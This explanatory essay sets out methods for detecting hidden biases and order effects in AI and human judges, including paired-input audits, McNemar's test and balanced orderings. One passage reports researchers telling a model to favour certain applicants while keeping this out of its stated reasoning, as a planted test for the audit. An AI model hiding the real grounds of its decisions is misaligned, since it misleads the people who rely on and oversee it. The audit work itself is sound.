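The 100 runs sample the randomness in one model's responses to one case with one set of instructions, as if one judge had decided the same appeal 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. An interval calculated from 31 judges indicates what other judges like them might do, whereas one calculated from 100 runs of GPT-4o indicates what more runs of GPT-4o would do. A million runs would make that interval tiny but provide no information about another model, another case or another wording of the instructions. Posner and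 Saran make a similar point and warn against reading their p-values as if each run were an independent decision-maker.

Changing the instructions sometimes changed the result. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it showed no sympathy effect, and in its explanations the defendant's good points were often dismissed as irrelevant. But when they asked it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right, its decisions differed between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants (p = 0.012). Its explanations did not mention sympathy, so this could be a hidden influence. Posner and Saran report that the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the human judges did, although they describe the effect as bringing the model closer to the judges. They had also tried at least six sets of instructions.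 Correcting for six attempts lowers the 5 per cent threshold to 0.008, which the result does not meet.

Other models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests, covering six more models and different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In 12 of the tests, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But the defendant made a difference in four:

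- Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, was harsher on Vuković at both temperature settings.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was harsher on him at one setting but not at the other.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on Horvat at one setting.

At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce an average of fewer than one such result in 14 tests. So at least some of these models probably did respond to the defendant, and GPT-4o's result doesn't hold for language models in general. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a broader test of judicial fairness, also found pronounced biases linked to demographic labels.

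Posner and Saran suggest that newer models may have responded to the defendant because they read the full documents, whereas the summaries given to GPT-4o left out the subtle cues. This explanation doesn't fit their description of the materials. The details that made each man likeable or unlikeable were only in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

In the car accident case, Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every run, so changing the sympathetic party didn't alter any of their decisions. This is stronger evidence of no effect than two similar averages, which can hide effects in opposite directions. But this case had a fairly clear legal answer, and an irrelevant factor may have more effect in a close case.

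### Assigning cases to judges, and files to models

Many courts already assign cases to judges at random. If one judge grants far more requests than a colleague who receives the same kinds of case, the difference comes from the judges. *Does the Judge Matter?* (Eisenberg, Fisher and Rosen-Zvi, 2012) used this idea to study 3,986 votes by justices of Israel's Supreme Court in criminal appeals that the court had to hear. The justices' chances of voting for the defendant differed by as much as 15 per cent.

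Even this assignment wasn't fully random. The court also considered the justices' specialisms, seniority and workload, and the researchers had to adjust for all three. They warn that many studies of judges assume assignment is random when it isn't.

The larger limitation is that the randomly assigned factor is the entire judge. Two justices may differ in ideology, experience, sex and working habits, none of which was randomly assigned separately. Women on the court voted for defendants about 2 to 3 per cent more often than men did, but this difference depended on including one particular justice. Female defendants were about 17 per cent more likely than male defendants to receive a favourable vote, but defendants' sex was not randomly assigned either, so the women may have had stronger appeals.

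Comparing judges also can't reveal an influence they all share. Suppose every judge is 20 percentage points more likely to uphold a conviction when the defendant shows no remorse. Random assignment gives each judge the same mixture of defendants, so they may all uphold convictions at the same rate. Spamann and Klöhn could detect an influence of this kind because they varied the defendant.

The AI counterpart is to send the same file to several models, which completely removes differences in case mix. But if one model approves a loan and another rejects it, the disagreement could come from their training, their instructions or randomness in a single run, so it doesn't identify any feature of the application as the cause.

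Agreement between models is just as easy to misread. *Comparing AI and Human Judges* reports that the sentences models proposed were consistent across runs and between models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested was closer to the human judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were, and treats this as a sign of accuracy. But if an irrelevant factor influences most judges, it also influences their average, and a model that matches the average will reproduce that influence.

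Suppose a bank sends the same 200 applications to two models. Half the applicants belong to one religion and half to another. One model approves 85 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second, and the other approves 55 and 45 per cent. The 30-point difference between the models doesn't show whether religion affects either model's decisions. The 10-point gap within each model might be due to religion, income or debt. To find out, an auditor has to change the religion in the files.

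## Order effects when cases are decided in sequence

The Israeli parole records cannot show whether a prisoner's place in the queue changed the ruling, because accounts of how the queue formed conflict. A researcher who can shuffle the cases avoids this problem. Place in the queue might matter because a case comes early or late, or because of the decision just before it. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied how the previous decision affected asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups tended to alternate, so a yes in one case made a yes in the next less likely.

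### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 US judges between 1985 and 2013. A judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a refusal. Some judges grant or refuse almost everyone from certain countries, so the order of cases can have little effect on those decisions. When the researchers left out those decisions and compared only cases of the same type on the same day, the difference rose to 3.3 points. The 0.5-point difference better describes asylum judges as a whole.

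In an experiment in India, the loan officers each reviewed six old applications per session. When their pay did not depend on accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before. Among officers who approved between 30 and 70 per cent of applications in their other sessions, the difference was 23 points when pay did not depend on accuracy and 5 points when it did. Umpires were 0.9 points less likely to call a pitch a strike (inside the zone where the batter should be able to hit it) if they had just called one. The effect was at least ten times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

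The order of cases is most clearly random for the loan officers, because the experimenters shuffled the files themselves. Asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in the order they arrive. A war might still send many similar applicants to a court at once, so Chen and colleagues controlled for the recent grant rates of the other judges there. Such a surge would make neighbouring decisions more alike, which could hide a tendency to alternate between granting and denying asylum but not create one. In the parole study, by contrast, the missing confounder biased the results in the same direction as the claimed effect.

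Pitchers choose where to throw, so the order of pitches isn't random. But a tracking system had recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

Chen and colleagues also had to avoid creating reversals through their own calculations. Researchers often allow for strict and lenient judges by comparing each decision with that judge's overall average. Suppose a judge grants five of ten requests. The other nine decisions include four grants (44 per cent) if the one set aside is a grant, and five (56 per cent) if it is a refusal. Each grant therefore appears to make the others less likely, even if the judge decided by tossing a coin. With about 420 decisions per judge, this bias would be about a quarter of a percentage point, or half of the 0.5-point estimate. Chen and colleagues avoided it by leaving the current decision out of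 the judge's average.

The loan experiment had a similar bias by design. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the files surrounding a good loan were slightly worse than average. This made little difference because the officers were poor at telling good loans from bad, approving 78 per cent of the good ones and 62 per cent of the bad ones. At those rates, the fixed mixture would lower the approval rate after an approval by only about 0.6 percentage points, compared with the 8 points observed. The observed drop also remained when the researchers controlled for whether the current loan was good.

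Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is unlikely to occur by chance. A judge who holds this belief and has just granted asylum expects the next case to be weaker. The researchers couldn't rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was strong.

### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

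A researcher can present the same cases to a language model in hundreds of different orders. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 30 research proposals. Each model received all 30 in one shared context (the text it works from) and accepted or rejected them one after another. It did this in 200 random orders, which were the same for all three models.

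Gemini accepted 73.0 per cent of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that followed an acceptance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 6.4-point gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points.

To separate the possible causes, Li and Ding fitted a version of logistic regression. If p is the probability that the model accepts a proposal, then

log[p/(1 − p)] = θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γF + u

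- θ is the quality of the proposal, as this particular model judges it. Each proposal has its own value, which stays the same in all 200 batches.
- Y₁ is 1 if the model accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it. β₁ is the resulting change in the log odds. Y₂ and Y₃ do the same for the proposals two and three places back.
- F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest. That proposal has no predecessor, and γ allows the model to treat it differently.
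- u is the batch effect. It is a random amount that applies to the whole batch, because a model may be more lenient in one batch than in another.

For Gemini, only the most recent rating mattered. Its β₁ was −0.53, so an acceptance multiplied the odds of accepting the next proposal by about 0.59. A proposal with a 50 per cent chance after a rejection would have a 37 per cent chance after an acceptance, while a 95 per cent chance would fall only to 92 per cent. Claude's ratings depended on the previous three, and being first made a large difference. For six equally good proposals, Li and Ding's fitted equation for Claude gives the first a 91 per cent chance of acceptance and the second 42 per cent.

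For these models, a case's place in the queue changes its outcome. Li and Ding collected 100 new batches to check the equation's predictions of how often each combination of ratings would occur one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the 95 per cent prediction intervals. But the new batches contained the same 30 proposals, so the check provides little evidence about other tasks. Li and Ding recommend choosing a new version of the equation for each task and judge.

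### The gap that shuffling creates

Part of Gemini's raw gap would exist even if no rating affected another. The calculation below checks the raw figures and is not one of Li and Ding's results.

Suppose a judge always accepts the same 21 of the 30 proposals and always rejects the other 9, whatever the order. Each batch contains every proposal once, so the proposal after any given one is equally likely to be any of the other 29. The judge would accept 20 of those 29 (69.0 per cent) after an acceptance and 21 (72.4 per cent) after a rejection. This difference of 1/29, or 3.4 points, arises only because an acceptance leaves a slightly weaker pool, but it makes the judge seem stricter after accepting something.

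Real judges are less consistent than this. If m is the average chance of acceptance over the 30 proposals and s² is the variance of those chances, the gap due to the pool alone is

s² / [29 × m(1 − m)].

The pool's contribution is zero if every proposal has the same chance. It reaches its maximum of 1/29 if the judge always makes the same decision about each proposal, because s² then equals m(1 − m). The pool can therefore account for at most 3.4 of Gemini's 6.4 points. The whole confidence interval lies above 3.4, though its lower end is close.

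The θ terms in Li and Ding's equation remove this part of the gap. Over 200 batches, most proposals appear many times after an acceptance and many times after a rejection, and the equation in effect compares the same proposal's outcomes in the two cases.

Differences between batches distort the raw gap in the opposite direction. If a model accepted 80 per cent of proposals in half of the batches and 60 per cent in the rest, it would accept 71 per cent after an acceptance and 67 per cent after a rejection, because acceptances are more common in the lenient batches. Gemini's leniency did vary between batches. The shrinking pool exaggerates the tendency to reverse, while the batch differences hide some of it. The raw gap is therefore a poor measure of the effect without the full equation.

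### Balanced orders

Random shuffling treats every item fairly in the long run, but in a small number of batches one proposal may come first more often than another. A Williams square is a set of orders that removes this unevenness. Each item appears once in every position, and each item comes immediately after every other item exactly once. For four items, it looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
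|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Batch 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Batch 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Batch 4 | D | A | C | B |

A Williams square exists for any even number of items and needs as many batches as there are items. Li and Ding simulated judges that had to find the best of six items in 6, 12 or 18 batches. With a judge based on Claude, for which the first position mattered greatly, Williams squares raised the chance of picking the right item by 1 to 3 percentage points over random shuffling. With a judge based on Gemini, they made no detectable difference. The gain is small but requires no extra batches.

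Neither method makes an individual decision independent of order. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that designs of this kind average a model's preferences without correcting them.

### Comparing two groups

People who use language models as judges often shuffle the items many times and average the ratings. Li and Ding show that this is a sound way to find the best item if that item is clearly better than the rest. The method can mislead when used to judge whether one group of items is better than another.

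This happens because acceptance rates are not proportional to quality as the equation measures it. Suppose every proposal in group B has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, or odds of 1 to 3. In group A, half the proposals have odds of 3 to 1 (75 per cent) and half have odds of 1 to 27 (about 4 per cent). Both groups have the same average log odds, but the judge accepts 39 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. Group A appears better only because its proposals vary more.

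Adding more batches makes this worse because it makes the estimate of the misleading difference more precise. In one of Li and Ding's simulations, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality but very different spreads. A test at the 5 per cent level gave a false positive in 18 per cent of trials with 30 batches and in 55 per cent with 150. With a standard test, fitting the equation and comparing the average θ in each group kept the error rate close to 5 per cent.

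They found a similar disagreement in real data. The same three models judged whether 30 pairs of statistical terms were meaningfully related. One computer method had selected half of the pairs, and a rival method had selected the other half. People had preferred the first method's pairs in an earlier study by Li and that method's other inventors. Simple averages of the models' judgments also favoured the first method for GPT-5.4-mini, were inconclusive for Claude, and significantly favoured the rival for Gemini. With the equation, the results favoured the first method for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude and were inconclusive for Gemini.

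Whether the simple average is wrong depends on the question. A bank that wants to know which group of applicants receives more loans needs the approval rates, and in the example the judge does accept more of group A. But it is a mistake to treat that difference as a difference in average quality. Neither figure shows that a model responded to group membership, because shuffling randomises only the order of the applications.

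### The recorded decision and the facts of the case

Li and Ding randomised the order of the proposals but not the previous rating. A model that has just accepted a proposal has usually just read a good one, so the effect could come from the acceptance or from comparing the next proposal with a good one. Chen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the judges they studied.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, varied the two separately. Companies sometimes build systems that retrieve similar past cases and show them to a language model next to the written policy. The researchers wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under nine real policies in paraphrase, and chose 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, sometimes approved and sometimes refused. They then showed it each request with three past cases, which were near-copies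 of the request with a few facts changed. In some versions the changed facts called for approval under the policy, and in others for refusal. The researchers labelled the past cases "approve" or "deny" regardless of the facts, or left the labels out. DeepSeek approved these shares of the new requests:

| Facts of the past cases | Labelled "deny" | No label | Labelled "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
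| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Call for refusal | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. But without labels, DeepSeek's approval rate was 23.9 points lower when the past cases deserved approval on their facts than when they didn't.

In one case, an Airbnb guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs when it was given no past cases. It approved none of six when given three weak past complaints labelled "deny", and all six when the same complaints were labelled "approve". The reason published for one of those approvals cites the policy's rule on advertised amenities.

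Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the labels, by 11 to 28 points on the same past cases. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from the labels in one of two sets of tests. The effect of the facts was more consistent, with all six Claude and GPT models approving fewer requests next to unlabelled past cases that deserved approval.

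This may help explain the reversals in Li and Ding's data. When the past cases shown to DeepSeek resembled a different request under the same policy, the label effect shrank to 6.3 points, with an interval that included zero, but strong past cases still lowered approvals by 16.7 points. Research proposals are seldom near-copies of one another either, so comparison with a strong neighbour may matter more than that neighbour's acceptance. However, DeepSeek was not among Li and Ding's judges, and their proposals were a very different kind of case. The direction of the effect can also vary between models. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), seeing correct answers from others made some models rate a given answer higher and other models rate it lower.

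Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1. Errors in a company's records could therefore spread to new decisions. When a keyword search chose the past cases and the researchers reversed every stored label, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels.

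Yao and colleagues chose requests based on decisions DeepSeek made before any past cases were added, then compared the same requests under every condition. Selecting on those decisions therefore doesn't create the label effect, but it limits the result to close calls. The average effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where most requests have a clear answer.

### Judging each case in a fresh context

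The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every case, so that the model cannot see earlier cases or its answers to them. Temkit (2026) recommends this in *AMEL*, after testing 12 models on code reviews, online comments and meals. Each model judged the same items alone and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The model's most common verdict differed between the two conditions in 15 per cent of comparisons, although some of those differences would have occurred by chance.

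The direction of the change is less certain. Temkit concludes that most models drift towards their previous answers, the opposite of what Li and Ding found. But in a separate test on code reviews, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "yes" was 0.13 without any history and rose after a history of either mostly "yes" or mostly "no". A simple drift towards previous answers doesn't explain the rise after mostly "no".

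Another of Temkit's tests has the same main problem as the parole data. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, ordered from clearly good to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7 to 100 per cent, which Temkit attributes to the models' growing history of answers. But the items were getting worse, so the share would have risen even if the models had judged each item in a separate conversation.

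Judging each case in a fresh context costs more because the model has to process the instructions again each time. *SEFORA* (2026), which used a language model to score pairs of comments on student essays, had a scoring guideline of nearly 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that companies charge by. If each case adds 200 tokens, judging 50 cases separately takes 50 × 2,200 = 110,000 input tokens. Judging them together takes 2,000 + 50 × 200 = 12,000, about a ninth as many. In *SEFORA*, batches of 50 agreed with human scores about as well as separate calls did, but two methods can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about which cases pass.

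Temkit suggests reserving fresh contexts for cases on which the model is uncertain and shuffling the rest, since earlier cases moved the uncertain verdicts about twice as much. A bank could check its batches for order effects by rerunning a sample of applications alone and counting how many decisions change. Running some of them alone twice beforehand would show how often decisions change by chance.

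Starting a new conversation for each case doesn't remove the influence of past decisions if the system adds those decisions to it. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek made each decision in a separate call, and the labels on past cases still changed its decisions. The bank would also have to remove the past cases, or at least test what happens when their labels change.

Some tasks, such as choosing which of two applicants to interview, require the model to read both cases together. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when it came second. An employer can run each pair in both orders, at twice the cost. If the model picks the second résumé both times, its answers give no reason to prefer either applicant, and someone else has to decide.

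## Paired-input tests of AI decisions

An auditor can test whether religion affects a bank's model by changing only the religion on an application, running both versions and comparing the decisions. This is a paired-input test, the main design for auditing AI decisions. It comes from studies of human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each one a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many researchers regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

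An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so these studies usually compare averages over different résumés. An auditor can give both versions to a language model that has no memory of earlier runs. Everything the auditor leaves unedited is the same in both, including features nobody thought to record, so the kind of confounder that complicated the parole study can't cause a difference between the two decisions.

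### From applications to pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole design, including the choice of factors to test. Their audit works as follows:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the letter. For each factor it writes one instruction for moving an application towards it and one for moving it away.
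3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions and writes two versions of each application.
4. A third model, GPT-5.2, rates up to 100 pairs per factor on how cleanly they isolate it, from 1 to 5. The factor stays in the audit if at least three quarters of its pairs score 4 or 5.
5. The model under test decides both versions, once each, and gives its reasons. The researchers start with about 200 applications and roughly double the number at each stage.
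6. After each stage, a statistical test determines whether the audit reports the factor, drops it or continues.

The audit also drops factors that the model often cites as reasons, since those influences aren't hidden.

For loans, o3 proposed 256 factors. The researchers removed 65 as duplicates and 39 for poor edits, which left 152. o3 saw only 30 applications and none of the decisions, so it could not select factors based on chance correlations with approval. But the audit can't detect an influence that o3 doesn't propose unless an auditor adds it by hand.

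### McNemar's test and the loan example

In one of the loan tests, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applications 3.7 percentage points more often when the edit pointed to a minority religion than when it pointed to a majority one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tests (p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷).

This p-value comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs. Let b be the number of applications that Claude approved only in the minority-religion version, and c the number that it approved only in the majority-religion version. If religion made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and b and c would be about the same. The test measures how far apart they are:

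z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By chance alone, z is above 2 or below -2 about 5 per cent of the time. The reported p-value corresponds to a z of about 4.9.

Arcuschin and colleagues don't report b and c for this test, but the other figures imply them. For the 2,500 applications they use to illustrate the result, b − c is 0.037 × 2,500, or about 92, and b + c must be about (92/4.9)², or 355. That makes 224 reversals in favour of the minority religion and 131 against.

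The total of 2,500 is probably wrong. In their table of results, the researchers mark the religion test as stopped early and give the effect a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which is wider than their method could produce with 2,500 applications. Claude's test for ethnicity stopped after 1,490 applications and has an interval of the same width. If the religion test also used 1,490, there were about 126 discordant pairs, 91 in favour and 35 against.

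The average effect is well established with either count. The published interval is so wide because its formula treats the two versions as if they came from different applicants, and so loses the precision gained by pairing. An interval based on the discordant pairs runs from about 2.2 to 5.2 points, whether the total was 1,490 or 2,500. The same problem explains why 17 of the 52 influences the paper reports have published intervals that include zero, although all 52 passed McNemar's test.

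### Testing dozens of factors

Claude's ordinary reasoning already cited 68 of the 152 loan factors often enough for the audit to drop them. That left 84 to test. Dividing the usual 5 per cent threshold by that number, a step called the Bonferroni correction, gives the threshold for each factor:

0.05 / 84 = 0.0006

This corresponds to a z of about 3.4. The correction limits the chance of even one false positive among the 84 tests to about 5 per cent. It applies separately to each of the study's 21 combinations of model and task, so one or two of them might still contain a false positive.

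Checking the results after every stage creates a second problem, because each check is another opportunity for a random difference to cross the threshold. The O'Brien–Fleming method compensates by requiring much stronger evidence in the early checks. The z a factor needs at each check is the final threshold divided by √t, where t is the share of the applications used so far. In Claude's loan tests, the required z was about 12 after 200 applications, 4.4 after 1,490 and 3.4 after all 2,500. Religion had a z of 4.9 after 1,490 applications, so testing for it could stop there.

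The audit also drops a factor early if it has at least 25 discordant pairs and a simulation estimates that its chance of passing by the end is below 1 per cent. Together the two rules cut the cost of the study by about a third, to roughly $5,000, or $97 for each reported influence.

Strict significance thresholds make small effects easy to miss. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, and a threshold of 0.001, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 percentage points. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an effect of 3.1 points would be enough for the same chance of detection.

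The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report are more likely to be too high than too low. They suggest reading the sizes as lower bounds because the procedure suppresses borderline results, but leaving those results out makes the average of the remaining ones larger. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong also tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up.

### Seven models and three tasks

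The researchers tested seven models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced most of them. The models screened 1,336 résumés for an IT job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table lists the main hidden influences, their sizes in percentage points, and the number of models in which the researchers found each one.

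| | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 1.5–2.8 (5 models) | 2.6–6.0 (3 models) |
| Ethnic minority over majority | 2.7–5.1 (5 models) | 2.0–6.0 (2 models) | 2.6–5.8 (4 models) |
| Minority religion over majority | – | 3.7 (1 model) | – |
| Correct English over errors | – | 2.1–4.8 (3 models) | – |
| Formal over casual tone | – | 3.3–4.4 (2 models) | – |
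| Fluent Spanish over none | 4.0 (1 model) | – | – |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every ethnicity effect favoured the minority. The audit often tested the same thing several times with different edits, so these results are not all independent. In hiring alone, six of the reported factors concerned gender. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but they have no direct evidence for this.

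A factor marked with a dash may still have had an effect. In most such cases, the model cited the factor as a reason too often for it to count as hidden. In others, the test was inconclusive or o3 hadn't proposed the factor.

To test whether the audit can detect real influences, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The audit detected 34 of the 40 influences planted this way, all in the right direction. It is less reliable for weak influences that nobody planted. In five repetitions of the loan audit on Gemma 3 12B, it detected a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No detected effect changed direction between repetitions.

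### Chance reversals and repeated runs

Many of the 126 discordant pairs in the loan example probably had nothing to do with religion. Claude decided each version only once, and its answers vary by chance. If Claude approves an application 70 per cent of the time whatever the applicant's religion, its two decisions will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, of pairs. If a tenth of the 1,490 applications were complete toss-ups and Claude was certain about the rest, chance would produce about 75 discordant pairs, split roughly evenly between the two directions.

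All 35 reversals against the minority religion may have been due to chance. Chance would then have produced a similar number of the 91 reversals in its favour, leaving about 56 due to the edit. Or the edit may have caused every reversal, helping 91 applicants and harming 35. The average effect is the same either way, and the counts can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

The researchers illustrate the effect with an applicant called Miguel Garcia, whom Claude rejected in one version and approved in the other. When Claude rejected him, it treated his debts as an insurmountable concern, but when it approved him, it found that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Two runs are not enough to tell whether the edit changed the decision or whether Claude's decision on Garcia would have varied between runs anyway.

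Running the same version twice shows how often a model changes its mind without any edit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, an October 2026 study, did this with AI judges that choose the better of two answers to a question. They tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They sent every original prompt twice, then sent versions with a cue that should make no difference, such as a claim that 90 per cent of people prefer one of the answers. Their measure of bias is the excess:

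excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat

The correction matters because models differ widely in consistency. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 per cent of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again, while most of the typed decision models changed almost none. If the researchers had counted all changed verdicts, the median typed decision model would have looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests. It was more robust in only three when they counted just the excess over the changes seen with repeated prompts.

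The excess slightly understates the effect of a cue. In the researchers' example, a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue changes 20. Random changes return two of those 20 to the original verdict and alter eight of the other 80, so 26 verdicts differ. The excess is 26 − 10 = 16, although the cue changed 20. If random changes are equally common with and without the cue, the excess can't overstate the cue's effect, apart from sampling error.

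An auditor of loan decisions would benefit from both measures. McNemar's test misses effects that cancel out on average. Suppose a perfectly consistent model changes 12 of 100 decisions when the applicant's religion changes, six each way. McNemar's z is zero, but the excess is 12 per cent. However, the excess doesn't show which group benefits.

To find out what happened to Miguel Garcia, the auditor has to run both versions of his application many times, because neither measure is enough to tell. If Claude approved one version in 80 of 100 runs and the other in 50, the difference would be 30 points, give or take about 13, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The auditor should leave the original two runs out of this count, since the case was singled out only because they disagreed. Doing this for all 126 discordant pairs would take 25,200 runs, compared with 2,980 for the test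 that found them.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Pairing removes confounders in the original file but not those that the edit introduces. The rating step in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit removed 235 of 556 factors, or 42 per cent, for this reason. One removed factor was the prestige of a candidate's school. The edits often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, so the level of the degree changed too. The researchers also dropped résumé length, because GPT-4.1-mini couldn't shorten a résumé without deleting achievements. One researcher rated 75 pairs by hand, and the scores were within one point of GPT-5.2's in 80 per cent of cases.

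Some questionable edits still passed, including the one for formal tone. In the published example, the casual applicant wants $73,937 for "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants it for a "much-needed" vacation with family. The formal applicant has also been "diligently" managing money, while the casual one has been "pretty good" at it. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, and it may have been responding to the mention of family or diligence rather than the tone.

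The wording of an edit can change the result even when the factor is simple. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write the hiring edits from scratch three times and ran Gemma 3 12B without randomness, so any difference in the results came from the edits. For one gender factor, the estimated advantage for women was 2.0 points with the first two sets of edits and 0.2 with the third.

Names are the most common way to signal race, but they also signal other things. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names on their résumés. However, *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people are more likely to perceive a name as Black if it is common among the children of less educated Black mothers (DaShawn or Tanisha, for example) than if it is common among the children of highly educated ones (Jalen or Nia). Gaddis concludes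 that the results of audit studies probably depend on which names they use. Choosing names is therefore difficult for an auditor, because the names that signal race most clearly may also signal class most strongly.

A signal of lower class is unlikely to explain the hiring results in the table, because it would be expected to hurt applicants, and the names associated with Black people helped them. Such a signal could have made the racial effect look smaller than it was. Other edits are harder to interpret. One edit in the audit added membership of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity, to signal race, but this also suggests that the candidate is a man who went to university.

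In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) signalled race through colleges. To anonymous résumés, they added the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Matching the colleges by city and approximate academic standing rules out some alternative explanations, but they acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and academic focus. Their best evidence that race was responsible comes from altering the models' internal workings, which a behavioural audit can't do.

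An edit can also create an unlikely combination of traits. In the loan example, Miguel Garcia, whose name suggests a Hispanic background, is a Hindu in one version. If such combinations were more common in the minority-religion versions, part of the 3.7 points could be a response to unusual applicants. Claude does consider plausibility. In the ethnicity test, it rejected a white janitor because an income of $156,564 looked like possible fraud, but approved the same janitor as an African American and called the income strong.

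Control edits can separate some of these explanations. To interpret QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers, Arcuschin and colleagues gave four other models résumés that listed fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that the models weren't simply rewarding a second language and may have treated Spanish as a sign of ethnicity. But each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none passed the corrected threshold.

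Lukassen and colleagues used an even simpler control. Some of their prompts ended with a note that one of the AI assistants being compared "identifies as Black", or as a member of one of five other groups. Among the typed decision models, the median excess was 3 per cent for these notes and 4 per cent for a note that used "software engineer" instead. The models were therefore reacting to the presence of a note and not to the identity in it. Without the control, the researchers could have mistaken the 3 per cent excess for a small bias. An auditor who compares an application that mentions a religion with one that doesn't needs a similar control, such as a sentence about a chess club. Comparing two sentences of the same form, one for each religion, largely avoids the problem.

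### Whether race can be changed on its own

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raises an objection that better edits would not answer. She rejects the model of discrimination behind these studies, in which researchers measure the effect of race by imagining a change in the race of an otherwise identical person. In her view, social meanings and practices constitute a racial category, so a person's race could not change while the rest of their life stayed the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a blog post, makes the same objection to work on fairness in machine learning. It criticises the computer scientist Judea Pearl for asking whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been equal.

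Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that it both describes and evaluates an action. If she is right, comparing outcomes cannot identify discrimination without an account of what the category is and a moral theory of how people should treat its members.

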